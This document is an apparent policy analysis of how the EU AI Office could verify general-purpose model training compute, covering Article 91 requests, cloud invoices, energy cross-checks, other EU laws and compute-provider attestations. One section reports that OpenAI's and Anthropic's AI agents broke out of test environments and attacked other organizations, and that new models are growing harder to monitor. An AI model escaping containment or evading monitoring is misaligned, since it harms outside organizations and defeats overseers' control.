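Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for a company with a turnover below €500 million, and €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

The Commission can fine a company that breaches the Act's rules, ignores an Article 91 request, supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or refuses access to a model. It must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently. Negligence is easier to prove than intent. If a company forgets to disclose the cloud account of a research team it recently acquired, the Commission does not need to show that anyone meant to hide it.

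The maximum fine is the same for a missed notification and a misleading answer about it. A company that has already failed to notify might therefore see little extra risk in sending incomplete records, especially if it thinks nobody will find the rest. The article does not specify whether the Commission can add the two fines together. It does require the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and deliberate concealment would presumably make it more serious.

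### The implementing regulation

Articles 92(6) and 101(6) require the Commission to adopt detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to a fine. It combined both sets of rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers took effect. The Commission could request information before 10 August because Article 91 does not require such rules.

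The regulation lets the Commission request broad access to a model, as the law firm CMS pointed out when the regulation was a draft. This includes the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. But the machines that trained the model are the most useful for checking a compute figure, and the regulation mentions only those that host it. A company may have trained on a rented cluster and returned it months before the Commission asks.

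Outside experts must be independent. When appointing one, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with the company or another AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. It can choose experts through an open call, from a standing list, directly from the scientific panel, or under EU procurement rules.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The company can also see the documents the findings rely on, with business secrets removed. It can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

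The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and for continuing conduct that period starts only when the conduct ends. Each request for information restarts the period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court. The Commission can also reopen closed proceedings if it based its decision on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. A company that omits a compute supplier in 2026 may therefore still face proceedings if the missing invoices are found in 2030.

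### Compute records at second hand

The wording of Article 91 supports the argument that the AI Office can ask for cloud records. It distinguishes documentation that the company draws up from "any additional information", which can therefore include documents that the company did not write, such as an invoice from a compute provider. The information must help to assess compliance "with this Regulation", which includes the duty to notify under Article 52. Chip-hours are relevant to that duty because they help to show whether a model passed the threshold.

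Access to this second category matters most when the provider is an open-source developer whose models do not carry systemic risk. Such a developer may not have to keep the standard technical documentation, but it is still a model provider, so the Commission can ask it for invoices.

Suppose the AI Office examines the 100-billion-parameter model from the borderline case. The company declares 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which corresponds to about 6.3 million GPU-hours on H100 chips at 40% utilization. The AI Office requests the company's invoices, which total 9.0 million GPU-hours for the year. Only the invoices give an official reason to ask what the other 2.7 million GPU-hours were for. If the company's job logs show that 1.4 million of them were used to generate private training text, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the company should have notified.

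The AI Office can also use invoices to clear a company. If the company used only 2 million H100-hours in total, even a run with 8-bit numbers at 60% utilization could have performed no more than about 8.5 × 10^24 operations. The AI Office could then close the case without examining the architecture or the data, provided the company has handed over all its invoices.

### Where the copies fall short

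The company under examination selects the records. In the example, it might have rented the chips for text generation from a second cloud company. If it submits only the first company's invoices, they total 7.6 million GPU-hours and don't show that a second supplier exists. An official could ask for a list of every supplier or compare the invoices with the company's accounts. Either step would make an omission harder to hide, but the list and the accounts also come from the company.

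The implementing regulation requires companies to sign digital submissions with a qualified electronic signature, the most secure kind under EU law. The signature identifies the sender, but it does not prove that a cloud company issued the attached invoice or that the file contains every line of the original. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on how compute providers could help regulators, describes a stronger check, in which the developer declares its compute usage and the compute provider compares the declaration with what it observed. This check needs records from both parties, but under Article 91 the AI Office gets both sets from the developer.

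Under Article 91, the AI Office can request only information that is necessary for assessing compliance, and its requests must also be proportionate under general EU law. A request for chip contracts, invoices and job logs from one training period would be easy to justify for a model near the 10^25 FLOP threshold. It would be harder to justify the same request to a company whose largest known model took 10^23 FLOP to train, or a request for five years of every team's cloud use. The AI Office can avoid most of this difficulty by first asking for total chip-hours and suppliers, then requesting detailed logs only if the total is enough to have trained a model above the threshold.

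Cloud contracts often contain confidentiality clauses, particularly about prices and reserved capacity. A private contract cannot cancel a duty under EU law, and these clauses commonly allow disclosure when the law requires it. A company could still cite such a clause to argue for redactions or more time. The regulation allows extensions if the company gives good reasons before the deadline and the delay would not harm the investigation. Prices don't matter for a compute estimate, so the AI Office could accept invoices with the prices blacked out, as long as they still show the chip types and hours.

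The compute provider may also have an interest in keeping the documents confidential. Once formal proceedings are open, the regulation protects the business secrets of any person or company, and the Commission must tell whoever produced a document that others may gain access to it. A cloud company could therefore learn that its invoice is in the file and ask the Commission to keep parts of it secret. Such a request affects who can read the invoice but does not stop the Commission from obtaining it from the customer.

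A request covers records held outside the EU as long as the addressee is a model provider under the Act. The Act, as consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever those companies are established. A company therefore cannot refuse merely because its logs are on a server in Texas. It may have a stronger objection if a sister company rented the chips, because the contract then belongs to a company that is not the model's provider. Articles 91 and 92 do not settle whether a provider must obtain documents from its affiliates, and they include no power to search offices or data centers for them.

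Large developers that own their data centers may have no invoices for chip-hours. The AI Office would instead have to request internal equipment lists, cluster logs and perhaps electricity bills. Only the electricity bills would come from another company.

Second-hand records are therefore most useful against honest mistakes and disputes about what to count, where the company is willing to show its records but has interpreted them wrongly. Their usefulness against deliberate omission depends almost entirely on the threat of a fine, which is weak if the company believes the AI Office will never see the records that would reveal the omission.

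### Checking time, compute and energy against each other

Providers should have some of the relevant figures before the AI Office asks for them. Annex XI of the Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires a model's technical documentation to include the computational resources used for training (such as the number of floating-point operations), the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption.

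The transparency chapter of the code of practice, available as the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), covers this duty for companies that sign the code. They can record the information in its Model Documentation Form. According to the chapter, the duty applies to all providers of general-purpose models except those covered by the open-source exception, so companies that stay below 10^25 FLOP generally have to document these figures too.

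The figures should agree with each other, like the two compute estimates that Erben and colleagues proposed comparing. For energy, the calculation is

E = G · p

where

- E is the energy in kilowatt-hours;
- G is the number of GPU-hours;
- p is the average power per chip in kilowatts, including its share of the rest of the server, the network and the cooling.

An H100 chip alone can draw up to 0.7 kW, and about 1.3 kW is a reasonable estimate with its share of the other equipment. At 40% utilization, a 10^25 FLOP training run takes 7.0 million GPU-hours, so it should use 7.0 million × 1.3 = 9.1 million kilowatt-hours, or roughly 9 GWh. If the company used 10,000 chips for 29 days, the cluster would have drawn about 13 MW throughout.

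An official can now divide the declared energy by the declared GPU-hours to get the power per chip, and the declared compute by the GPU-hours to get the utilization. Values outside the normal range suggest a mistake or an omission. The table shows the results for a training run that really took 10^25 FLOP.

| What the company declares | GPU-hours | Energy | Compute (FLOP) | Implied power per chip | Implied utilization |
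|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true figures | 7.0 million | 9.1 GWh | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.3 kW | 40% |
| Half the compute | 7.0 million | 9.1 GWh | 5.0 × 10^24 | 1.3 kW | 20% |
| Half the compute and half the hours | 3.5 million | 9.1 GWh | 5.0 × 10^24 | 2.6 kW | 40% |
| Half of everything | 3.5 million | 4.6 GWh | 5.0 × 10^24 | 1.3 kW | 40% |

A company that halves only its compute figure has to explain a utilization of 20%, at the bottom of the usual range. If it also halves the hours but leaves the energy figure unchanged, each chip appears to draw 2.6 kW, which is too much for an H100 even with cooling included. But if it omits half the cluster from every figure, the figures agree.

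The test is also too imprecise for a model close to the threshold. If the true power per chip could be anywhere from 1.0 to 1.5 kW, depending on the building and the workload, 7.0 million GPU-hours could use between 7.0 and 10.5 GWh. A company that hides 15% of its compute stays well within that range. The number format adds a larger uncertainty, because an 8-bit run uses about half as much energy as a 16-bit run for the same number of operations. A declared 4.6 GWh could therefore come from a 16-bit run of 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP or an 8-bit run of 10^25 FLOP.

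The compute and energy figures may also cover different work. In the borderline case, generating the synthetic text used about 1.8 GWh and training on it used about 8.2 GWh. A company below the threshold may have documented only the compute that directly updated the model, while its energy figure covers both. The official should find out what each figure includes before treating a difference as evidence of concealment.

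Agreement between the figures is even weaker evidence if the company calculated one from the other. Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) explains in *Energy and resource efficiency* that a company that does not know its model's energy consumption can base the figure on the computational resources used. Such a company might multiply its GPU-hours by 1.3 kW. An official who divides the energy by the GPU-hours will then get 1.3 kW, whatever the chips consumed. The AI Office should therefore ask where the energy figure came from. A meter reading from the data center is additional evidence, and if the data center is rented, the reading would be one of the few figures in the documentation that came from the compute provider.

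### The first requests

The Commission first used Article 91 three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, dates the requests to 24 August 2026 and reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". The title probably comes from EU competition law, under which a company that ignores a simple request risks a fine only if the Commission follows it with a binding decision. Article 101 of the AI Act, however, allows a fine for failing to comply with any Article 91 request.

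The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed the requests in a Euractiv interview, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, says the Commission confirmed them at its midday press briefing on 1 September. Both accounts can be correct, since the briefing may have repeated what Virkkunen had already disclosed.

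The accounts also differ on the number of recipients. TIC's en la Web counts more than 30 companies for the requests as a whole. Euractiv, which spoke to Virkkunen and is more reliable here, reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, and gives no number for the separate questions about safety and security. Virkkunen did not name the companies, but confirmed that they included some developers of the most advanced models. She said the Commission had not written to every model provider, because it was already in close contact with some.

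According to Virkkunen, the safety questions concerned how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor the use of released models. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal inquiries. Neither account mentions training compute. The Commission does not appear to have published the questions in full, so they may have included one about compute, but it was evidently not a priority.

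The copyright questions show that the AI Office can write to dozens of companies at once. It could likewise ask every provider of a large general-purpose model, including those that had never notified, for its cumulative training compute and how it calculated the figure. Choosing the recipients would be harder, because anyone can see that a training-data summary is missing from a company's website, but a company that stayed below 10^25 FLOP and one that hid an overrun both publish nothing.

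Euractiv also reports that if a company does not reply to a request, the Commission can send a new one, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that too. Article 101 does not require this second chance. A company could delay a compute inquiry by ignoring the first request.

### Follow-up in the autumn

In October the Commission sent new requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of test environments over the summer and attacked other organizations. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the requests on 9 October, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) did so on 14 October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, explains that the AI Office acted after finding the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. It also quotes Virkkunen, who listed security,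 external evaluation and monitoring of use among the subjects. These closely match the subjects of the August requests, so she may have been describing both rounds.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), dated 24 November, relays a more specific list of the Commission's questions from the news outlet Rapporteur. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Compute is not on this list either. By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The article cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or in January.

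The dispute may nevertheless affect compute cases. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disputed whether the Act covers the incidents. Stanciuc explains that the incidents happened during testing, and that the Act exempts research. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A company could raise the same exemption against a demand for the training records of an unreleased model. If the Commission opens proceedings and a court accepts the exemption, the AI Office might have to wait until a model is released to demand those records.

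### Staff

Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that would use the new powers had 36 people in July 2026. They also have to evaluate models, read safety documents and follow up incidents, so only a few could work on compute. The copyright questions alone went to more than 30 companies. If the AI Office asked that many companies for a year of cloud invoices and job logs, the unit would have to examine nearly one company's records per staff member.

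A sensible first request from the AI Office would cover only total chip-hours by chip type, the number format, the number of training and generated tokens, and the source of the energy figure. Those answers fit on a page, and an official could use them to identify the few companies whose totals are consistent with training a model above the threshold. Only those companies would then need to provide full invoices and logs.

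In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organizations that work on AI policy, asked EU leaders in an open letter for more capacity of this kind. According to Uuk's summary, they pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and gave compute use as an example of a claim the EU should be able to verify.

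## Whether the Commission can go to the compute provider directly

The AI Office could trust a model provider's invoices more easily if the compute provider that issued them sent the office its own copies. The office is free to ask for them, but it is less clear whether the compute provider has to answer, or whether the office could use the answer in a dispute about a notification. Several EU laws let the Commission or national authorities demand information from companies, and an amendment in July 2026 gave the AI Office detailed inspection powers. None of them clearly obliges a compute provider to hand over training records so that the office can check a compute figure.

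### The July 2026 amendment

The European Union's Digital Omnibus rewrote Article 75(1) of the AI Act and added Articles 75a to 75d. Under these articles, the AI Office can demand documents, enter business premises, copy data, question staff and order a company to preserve its records, all of which would be useful to an official looking for an undeclared cluster.

However, the powers in Article 75a apply only to AI systems. In the Act, a system is a product such as a chatbot, and a general-purpose AI model is the component on which it runs. Article 75a grants its powers for the AI Office's tasks under Article 75(1), which makes the Office responsible for obligations "in relation to the following AI systems" and lists two kinds. The first is a system developed by the same company as the underlying model, or by the same undertaking. In EU law, an undertaking is an economic unit that can contain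 several legally separate companies. The second is a system that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. The duty to notify concerns models, and a recital explains that the Commission's competence over models comes from Article 88, which the Omnibus did not amend.

The powers also apply only to an "operator", which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 74* defines as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. A company that only rents out chips is none of these. The new articles therefore do not enforce the Chapter V duties of model providers or apply to an independent compute provider.

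Many large model providers are operators, because they sell chatbots built on their own models. The AI Office has stronger powers over such a company when investigating the chatbot than when investigating the model. It can inspect premises only in a chatbot case, where it can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that the company withholds information. The rules for models mention periodic penalties, but Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, pointed out that they don't specify the grounds for these penalties or the maximum amount.

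It is unclear whether the AI Office could use evidence from a chatbot case in a model case. Article 75a(8) lets it use the information it collects "only for the purpose of this Regulation", which means the whole AI Act, including Article 52. If officials lawfully copied a cluster log while inspecting a chatbot company, and the log showed a training run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, Article 75a(8) would not seem to stop them from opening a notification case.

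Officials could not easily use a chatbot inspection as a pretext, because they have to tell the company the subject and purpose of the investigation. Where national law requires a judge's authorization, the judge also checks that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive. For now, the rules on AI systems give the office little reason to ask about training compute. Annex IV of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to document the computational resources used to develop them, but the high-risk rules apply only from 2 December 2027 at the earliest.

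The wording on premises is also open to argument. Article 75a builds on the Market Surveillance Regulation, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), under which authorities can enter any premises that a company "uses" for its business. These might include a data center where a model provider rents chips. Article 75a(4) is narrower and refers to premises "located in the Union of the operator concerned". Under a recital of the Omnibus, the AI Office may not use the general power to circumvent such limits, so it probably cannot enter a compute provider's building, unless perhaps the model provider has leased all of it.

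### The October draft

The Commission published a draft implementing regulation with procedural rules for these new powers on 12 October 2026, took comments until 9 November, and planned to adopt it by the end of the year, according to Rijo's *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) still called it a draft on 19 November.

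The draft deals with access to the Commission's file, the protection of business secrets, and time limits for fines. As Rijo explains, Article 75(1) defines the draft's scope, so the draft too concerns AI systems. It could hardly do more, because Articles 75c and 75d authorize the Commission to settle only such procedural matters. A new duty for compute providers would require amending the Act.

### What Article 91 leaves out

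Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can question only the model provider. Article 67 of the Digital Services Act lets it question the platform under investigation and "any other natural or legal person" acting in the course of business who "may be reasonably aware of information relating to the suspected infringement". A cloud company that had supplied a training cluster would fit that description. The Digital Services Act also lets the Commission inspect these other companies' premises and fine them up to 1% of their annual turnover for misleading answers.

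The competition rules are even broader. Under Article 18 of Regulation 1/2003, the Commission can require "undertakings and associations of undertakings to provide all necessary information". It routinely questions the customers, suppliers and rivals of a company it suspects.

The drafters of the AI Act had both models available, since the Digital Services Act dates from 2022. They also borrowed from competition law elsewhere in the Act. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the procedure for model providers to offer binding commitments closely resembles the one in competition cases. The drafters therefore probably left other companies out of Article 91 deliberately. When the EU gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems in the Omnibus, it left Article 91 unchanged.

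The Act could be read more broadly. Under Article 89, the AI Office "may take the necessary actions to monitor" compliance by model providers (*Article 89 Monitoring Actions*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online edition of the Act). Recital 162, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88*, refers to "all necessary actions". If the office cannot check a compute figure without a compute provider's records, asking for them is arguably necessary.

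A general task of monitoring probably justifies a letter to the compute provider but not an order. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 164*, the AI Office investigates "in accordance with the powers provided for in this Regulation", and the recital's examples are the powers to request information, evaluate models and request measures. The Court of Justice held in its 1989 *Hoechst* judgment that public authorities need a legal basis to intervene in a company's private activities. A monitoring task is a weak basis for compelling a company that the Act does not otherwise regulate. Article 101 provides for fines only against model providers, so a compute provider could ignore the letter without penalty.

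A compute provider might also reasonably hesitate to volunteer evidence against a large customer because the customer and its advisers could see it. Under the implementing regulation for model cases, anyone who voluntarily supplies documents for formal proceedings agrees that the European Commission may give the accused company access to them. The Commission can redact business secrets from the version that the company itself reads, but the company's outside lawyers and technical experts normally see the full text.

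In April, Uuk proposed a formal procedure for outsiders to submit evidence, noting that interested third parties can submit observations in competition cases. Uuk mentioned civil society organizations, independent researchers and affected downstream companies, but not compute providers. The Commission did not include such a procedure in the final regulation.

### Information from other investigations

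Other parts of the Commission already question cloud companies. In November 2025 the Commission opened market investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant digital platforms. In such investigations it can ask about capacity, customers and contracts, and it could presumably learn which AI developers had reserved unusually large blocks of chips, if that were relevant.

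The AI Office cannot freely reuse answers that the Commission obtained under other laws. The Digital Markets Act limits the use of information collected under it to that law's purposes, and Article 28 of Regulation 1/2003 limits the use of information from competition cases to the purpose for which the Commission acquired it. A recital of the Omnibus permits information obtained under the Digital Services Act to be used under the AI Act, or the reverse, "only provided the undertaking agrees". The Commission also could not open a competition case to check a notification, because a request for information must serve the investigation it is part of.

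Officials may still be able to act on what they learn. In a 1992 judgment about Spanish banks, the Court of Justice held that national authorities could not use information from the Commission's competition files as evidence, but did not have to suffer "acute amnesia" and could consider it when deciding whether to open their own case. By analogy, a lead from a cloud investigation might prompt the AI Office to send the model provider an Article 91 request that names the supplier and the period. The provider would then find it much harder to leave invoices out of its answer. It is uncertain whether the reasoning extends to two departments of the Commission working under different laws, and confidentiality rules might prevent the first department from passing on the lead.

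### Market surveillance

National market surveillance authorities check whether products on sale comply with EU rules. Article 14 of the Market Surveillance Regulation requires member states to give these authorities the power to demand documents and data on "compliance and technical aspects of the product", wherever a company stores them. The authorities can also ask about the supply chain and make unannounced inspections. An authority with these powers could ask a company which cloud supplier it used, and then look for gaps in the records.

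The AI Act applies this regulation to AI systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, its references to a "product" include AI systems, and those to an "economic operator" include every operator listed in Article 2(1) of the Act. That list includes providers of general-purpose models. A model provider can therefore be an economic operator even though its model is not a product, so the authority can question the provider but has no product to ask about.

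The division of work between the AI Office and national authorities makes this route weaker still. When one company develops both the model and the system, the AI Office generally has exclusive competence. National authorities mostly supervise systems that companies build on somebody else's model, and those companies have no records of how the model was trained. Exceptions include AI in regulated products and systems for critical infrastructure, where a national authority may supervise a company that trained the model itself.

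A compute provider might also qualify as an economic operator in a less obvious way. The European Union extends the term to any other person with obligations relating to a product's manufacture or sale under the relevant EU law. Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires a provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with third parties that supply tools, services or components for it, and a recital lists model training as one purpose of these supplies. If renting out a cluster counts as such a service, the compute provider arguably has an obligation under the Act, and an authority could demand its records.

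The argument is clever but strained, because the agreement is meant to give the system's provider the information it needs, the product in question is still a high-risk system, and Article 25(4) does not apply before December 2027. An authority that relied on this argument to check a model's compute would risk a lawsuit over every step.

A cloud company can also be a distributor if it sells a customer's AI system through its own online marketplace, but its duties as a distributor would concern that system. The regulation separately requires online services to help authorities deal with the risks of products sold through them, so the marketplace might have to stop offering a dangerous system. Neither duty gives an authority a strong basis for demanding records of the chips the company rented out a year earlier.

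### The Data Act

The Data Act, Regulation (EU) 2023/2854, comes closer to giving the Commission this power. Chapter V lets the Commission require private companies to provide data that it needs in exceptional circumstances. These requests go to whoever holds the data. A compute provider could qualify because it holds the usage records of its own machines, even though it has no duties under the AI Act.

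An exceptional need can arise from a public emergency, such as a pandemic or a major cyberattack, but a doubtful compute figure doesn't qualify as one. It can also arise when a public body needs non-personal data to carry out a specific task that the law explicitly gives it. The AI Office could argue that supervising notifications is such a task and that chip-hours are non-personal data.

The Commission would also have to show that it had exhausted every other means of getting the data, including existing legal obligations. For the model provider's copies, it would first have to send an Article 91 request. No existing obligation covers the compute provider's own records. But the Data Act names new legislation among the other means, so a cloud company could reply that the EU should amend the AI Act if it wants these records.

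A more serious obstacle is Article 16 of the Data Act, which excludes requests made to investigate or prosecute criminal or administrative offences. The AI Act allows fines for failing to notify, so the AI Office would probably be investigating an administrative offence as soon as it suspected a particular company. It might avoid the exclusion by surveying all large training runs without suspecting anyone. But the Data Act requires requests to be specific and proportionate, and the Office would then struggle to explain why it needed one customer's records. In November 2025 the Commission proposed limiting the chapter to public emergencies, which would rule out these requests altogether.

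### Energy reports

Operators of EU data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment already report annual figures, including energy consumption, to public authorities under the Energy Efficiency Directive (Directive (EU) 2023/1791) and the rules that implement it. The reports go into a European database. The Commission publishes only aggregated figures and must keep those of individual sites confidential.

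The figures are annual totals for a whole building, with no breakdown by customer. A data center that draws 100 megawatts on average uses 876 GWh a year, so the 9.1 GWh for a training run of 10^25 FLOP would be about 1% of the total. An official could not distinguish that from the effect of the weather or a few new customers. The same run would stand out in a much smaller building, but an official still could not tell from the figure who had rented the chips or whether they were training a model.

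The reports would be more useful for ruling sites out. If a company claims it trained its model at a site that draws 2 MW in total, a 9.1 GWh run would have occupied the whole site for about 190 days. An official who knows the company rented the site for only two months could conclude that the compute came from elsewhere or that the total was lower. This assumes that the AI Office may consult confidential figures for an individual site, and the energy rules were not written for that purpose. This check also works only for data centers in the EU.

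### Companies in the same group

Some model providers train on hardware that belongs to their own corporate group. If one legal entity both develops the model and operates the data center, Article 91 covers all its records, including those an outside compute provider would hold.

Groups often divide these activities between subsidiaries. One might develop a model and place it on the market while another operates the chips. Under Article 3(3) of the AI Act, a provider is a "natural or legal person", so only the first subsidiary is the provider. In a competition case, the Commission could treat the whole group as one undertaking and address its questions to the parent company. The EU used that concept in the new Article 75(1), which covers systems and models from different companies in "the same undertaking", but did not add it to Article 91.

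The developing subsidiary would still find it hard to plead ignorance. It needs chip-hours or energy figures for its own compute estimate and technical documentation. If it can get those figures from its sister company, the AI Office can reasonably demand them too, and can fine the subsidiary for an incomplete answer. It is less certain that the subsidiary must obtain documents it has never needed, such as the sister company's complete list of jobs on the cluster. A group that expected an inquiry could arrange its internal reporting so that the developing subsidiary received only monthly totals.

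Article 75a could matter more for a sister company than for an independent compute provider. If the sister company uses the group's chatbot in its own work, it is a deployer within the same undertaking, and the AI Office can inspect its premises in the EU. However, the inspection would have to concern the chatbot. Inspectors could lawfully look for evidence of a prohibited practice, for example, but not count the chips on the same premises for a notification case.

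Cloud companies also hold minority stakes in AI developers that rent their chips. In EU competition law, companies generally belong to the same undertaking only if one exercises decisive influence over the other. A minority shareholder without that influence is a separate undertaking, whatever its commercial interest in the model, so the AI Office would have no more power over its records than over those of any other compute provider.

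### Training outside the EU

Many of the largest training clusters are outside the EU, especially in the United States. This makes little difference to an Article 91 request, because the request is addressed to the model provider, regardless of where it keeps its records. Chapter V also requires most model providers established outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU, whom the Commission can contact.

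Foreign law is unlikely to excuse a model provider either. In 2024 the European subsidiaries of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, asked the EU's General Court to suspend an order covering employees' mailboxes stored in China. The Commission was investigating Nuctech under its rules on foreign subsidies, and the subsidiaries argued that complying with the order would break Chinese law. The court's president refused their request. The decision was only interim, but a model provider that sold its product in the EU could expect a similar result if it claimed that foreign law protected its cluster logs.

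The Commission has much less power over a foreign compute provider. The provider may sell nothing in the EU, and the Act doesn't require it to appoint a representative there. Officials cannot search a building in Texas without the consent of the United States, and the new inspection powers cover only premises in the Union. The Market Surveillance Regulation provides for mutual assistance only between the market surveillance authorities of member states.

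Large American cloud companies have European subsidiaries, so the Commission may be able to approach a company inside the EU even when the training run took place abroad. However, the subsidiary may have signed the contract with the customer while another part of the group ran the chips. It might then hold the invoices but not the hardware logs. Under the competition rules, the Commission could avoid this problem by addressing the whole undertaking, but it has no equivalent power in a notification case, and the subsidiary could decline to answer.

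### The routes compared

The table assumes that the AI Office is trying to check the training compute of a general-purpose AI model.

| Route | Addressee | Trigger | Data obtainable | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 91 | Model provider | Information necessary to assess compliance; no suspicion needed | Invoices, contracts, logs and other records the model provider holds | The company under examination selects the records |
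| AI Act, Article 89 | Compute provider, by letter | Monitoring of model providers | Whatever it volunteers | No duty to answer and no fine |
| AI Act, Article 75a | Operators of certain AI systems | Supervision of those systems | Documents, data and access to premises in the EU | Does not cover models or independent compute providers |
| Digital Services Act, Article 67 | Platform and other businesses that may know of an infringement | Suspected infringement of that act | Information relevant to the infringement | Reuse for the AI Act requires the undertaking's consent |
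| Regulation 1/2003, Article 18 | Any undertaking | Competition investigation | All information necessary for that investigation | The AI Office cannot use it as evidence in a notification case |
| Market Surveillance Regulation, Article 14 | Economic operators | Checks on AI systems | Technical documents and supply-chain information | A model is not a product, and a compute provider is probably not an economic operator |
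| Data Act, Chapter V | Any company that holds the data, including a compute provider | Exceptional need | Possibly chip-hours and usage records | Excludes investigations of administrative offences |
| Energy Efficiency Directive | Data-center operators in the EU | Annual reporting | Energy consumption of a whole site | Does not identify customers or training runs |

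## Voluntary statements from compute providers

A compute provider that the AI Office cannot compel may still be willing to help. It could sign an attestation, a statement about which computing resources a customer used and how. The weakest kind is a letter confirming that a contract exists. It could also state a customer's GPU-hours, pay an independent auditor to examine that statement, or separate training from other work. The strongest evidence would come from the chips, which can sign records with built-in cryptographic keys.

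No compute provider is publicly known to have given a regulator such a statement about a model's training compute in 2025 or 2026. Such letters would normally be confidential, so a few may exist. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 mechanisms and concluded that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical means of checking them.

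### What a compute provider can observe

The idea of using compute providers in this way goes back largely to *Governing Through the Cloud*. Lennart Heim and colleagues based it partly on published privacy policies and six interviews with commercial compute providers. They found that the available data falls into four levels:

- Billing data, such as the type of chip and the hours of use. Every compute provider collects this, and customers can hardly falsify it.
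- Data about the cluster, such as power consumption and network traffic between machines. Compute providers already collect this for maintenance.
- Data about individual machines, such as how busy the chips and their memory are. Some compute providers collect this.
- The customer's code, training data and settings. Compute providers generally cannot inspect or keep these, by design.

A customer could disguise its work in the cluster and machine data, but its training would probably run more slowly.

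From these data, a compute provider can estimate a customer's compute by multiplying the hours by the chips' peak speed and an assumed utilization, or by using measurements from the chips. Both methods give an upper limit for any single model, because the compute provider cannot tell which operations contributed to which model. Erben and colleagues cite as an advantage of compute thresholds that compute providers could potentially verify usage without seeing proprietary information. Compute providers can verify hours this way, but not what the computation was for, which also affects the total.

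### Contract letters and statements of GPU-hours

A compute provider can confirm contracted capacity just by looking up the contract. Its letter might state that a customer reserved 10,000 H100 chips for the 31 days of March, which comes to 7.4 million GPU-hours. This would show that the customer could have used the chips, but not that it did. The AI Office would have to trust the signatory and assume that the customer had no other contracts with that provider. Any compute provider could write such a letter today, since businesses routinely confirm contracts and balances for each other's auditors. A letter confirming contracted capacity is also the only attestation that could accompany a notification sent before training begins.

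After the run, the compute provider could state the hours from its billing records, broken down by customer, period and chip type. The AI Office would have to trust the provider's metering and its matching of accounts to companies. The matching could miss some hours, because a research team might have its own account or rent chips through a reseller. Ansari rates billing records as deployable now.

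A voluntary statement from a compute provider is better evidence than invoices obtained from the model provider, because the model provider cannot remove a line from it. However, each compute provider sees only its own machines, so even an accurate statement would not reveal that the model provider also used a second compute provider.

### What 7.0 million GPU-hours can mean

Suppose a compute provider attests that a customer used H100 chips for 7.0 million hours. With 16-bit numbers, the hardware formula gives the following totals:

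| Utilization | Training compute | Compared with 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP | Below |
| 40% | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | Practically equal |
| 50% | 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP | Above |

The total passes the threshold at a utilization of about 40.1%. In an example in its guidelines, the European Commission assumes 50% for a model trained on H100s. An official who assumed the same would conclude that the company should have notified. If the company logged 35%, it can use the same accurate attestation to answer that the total was 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

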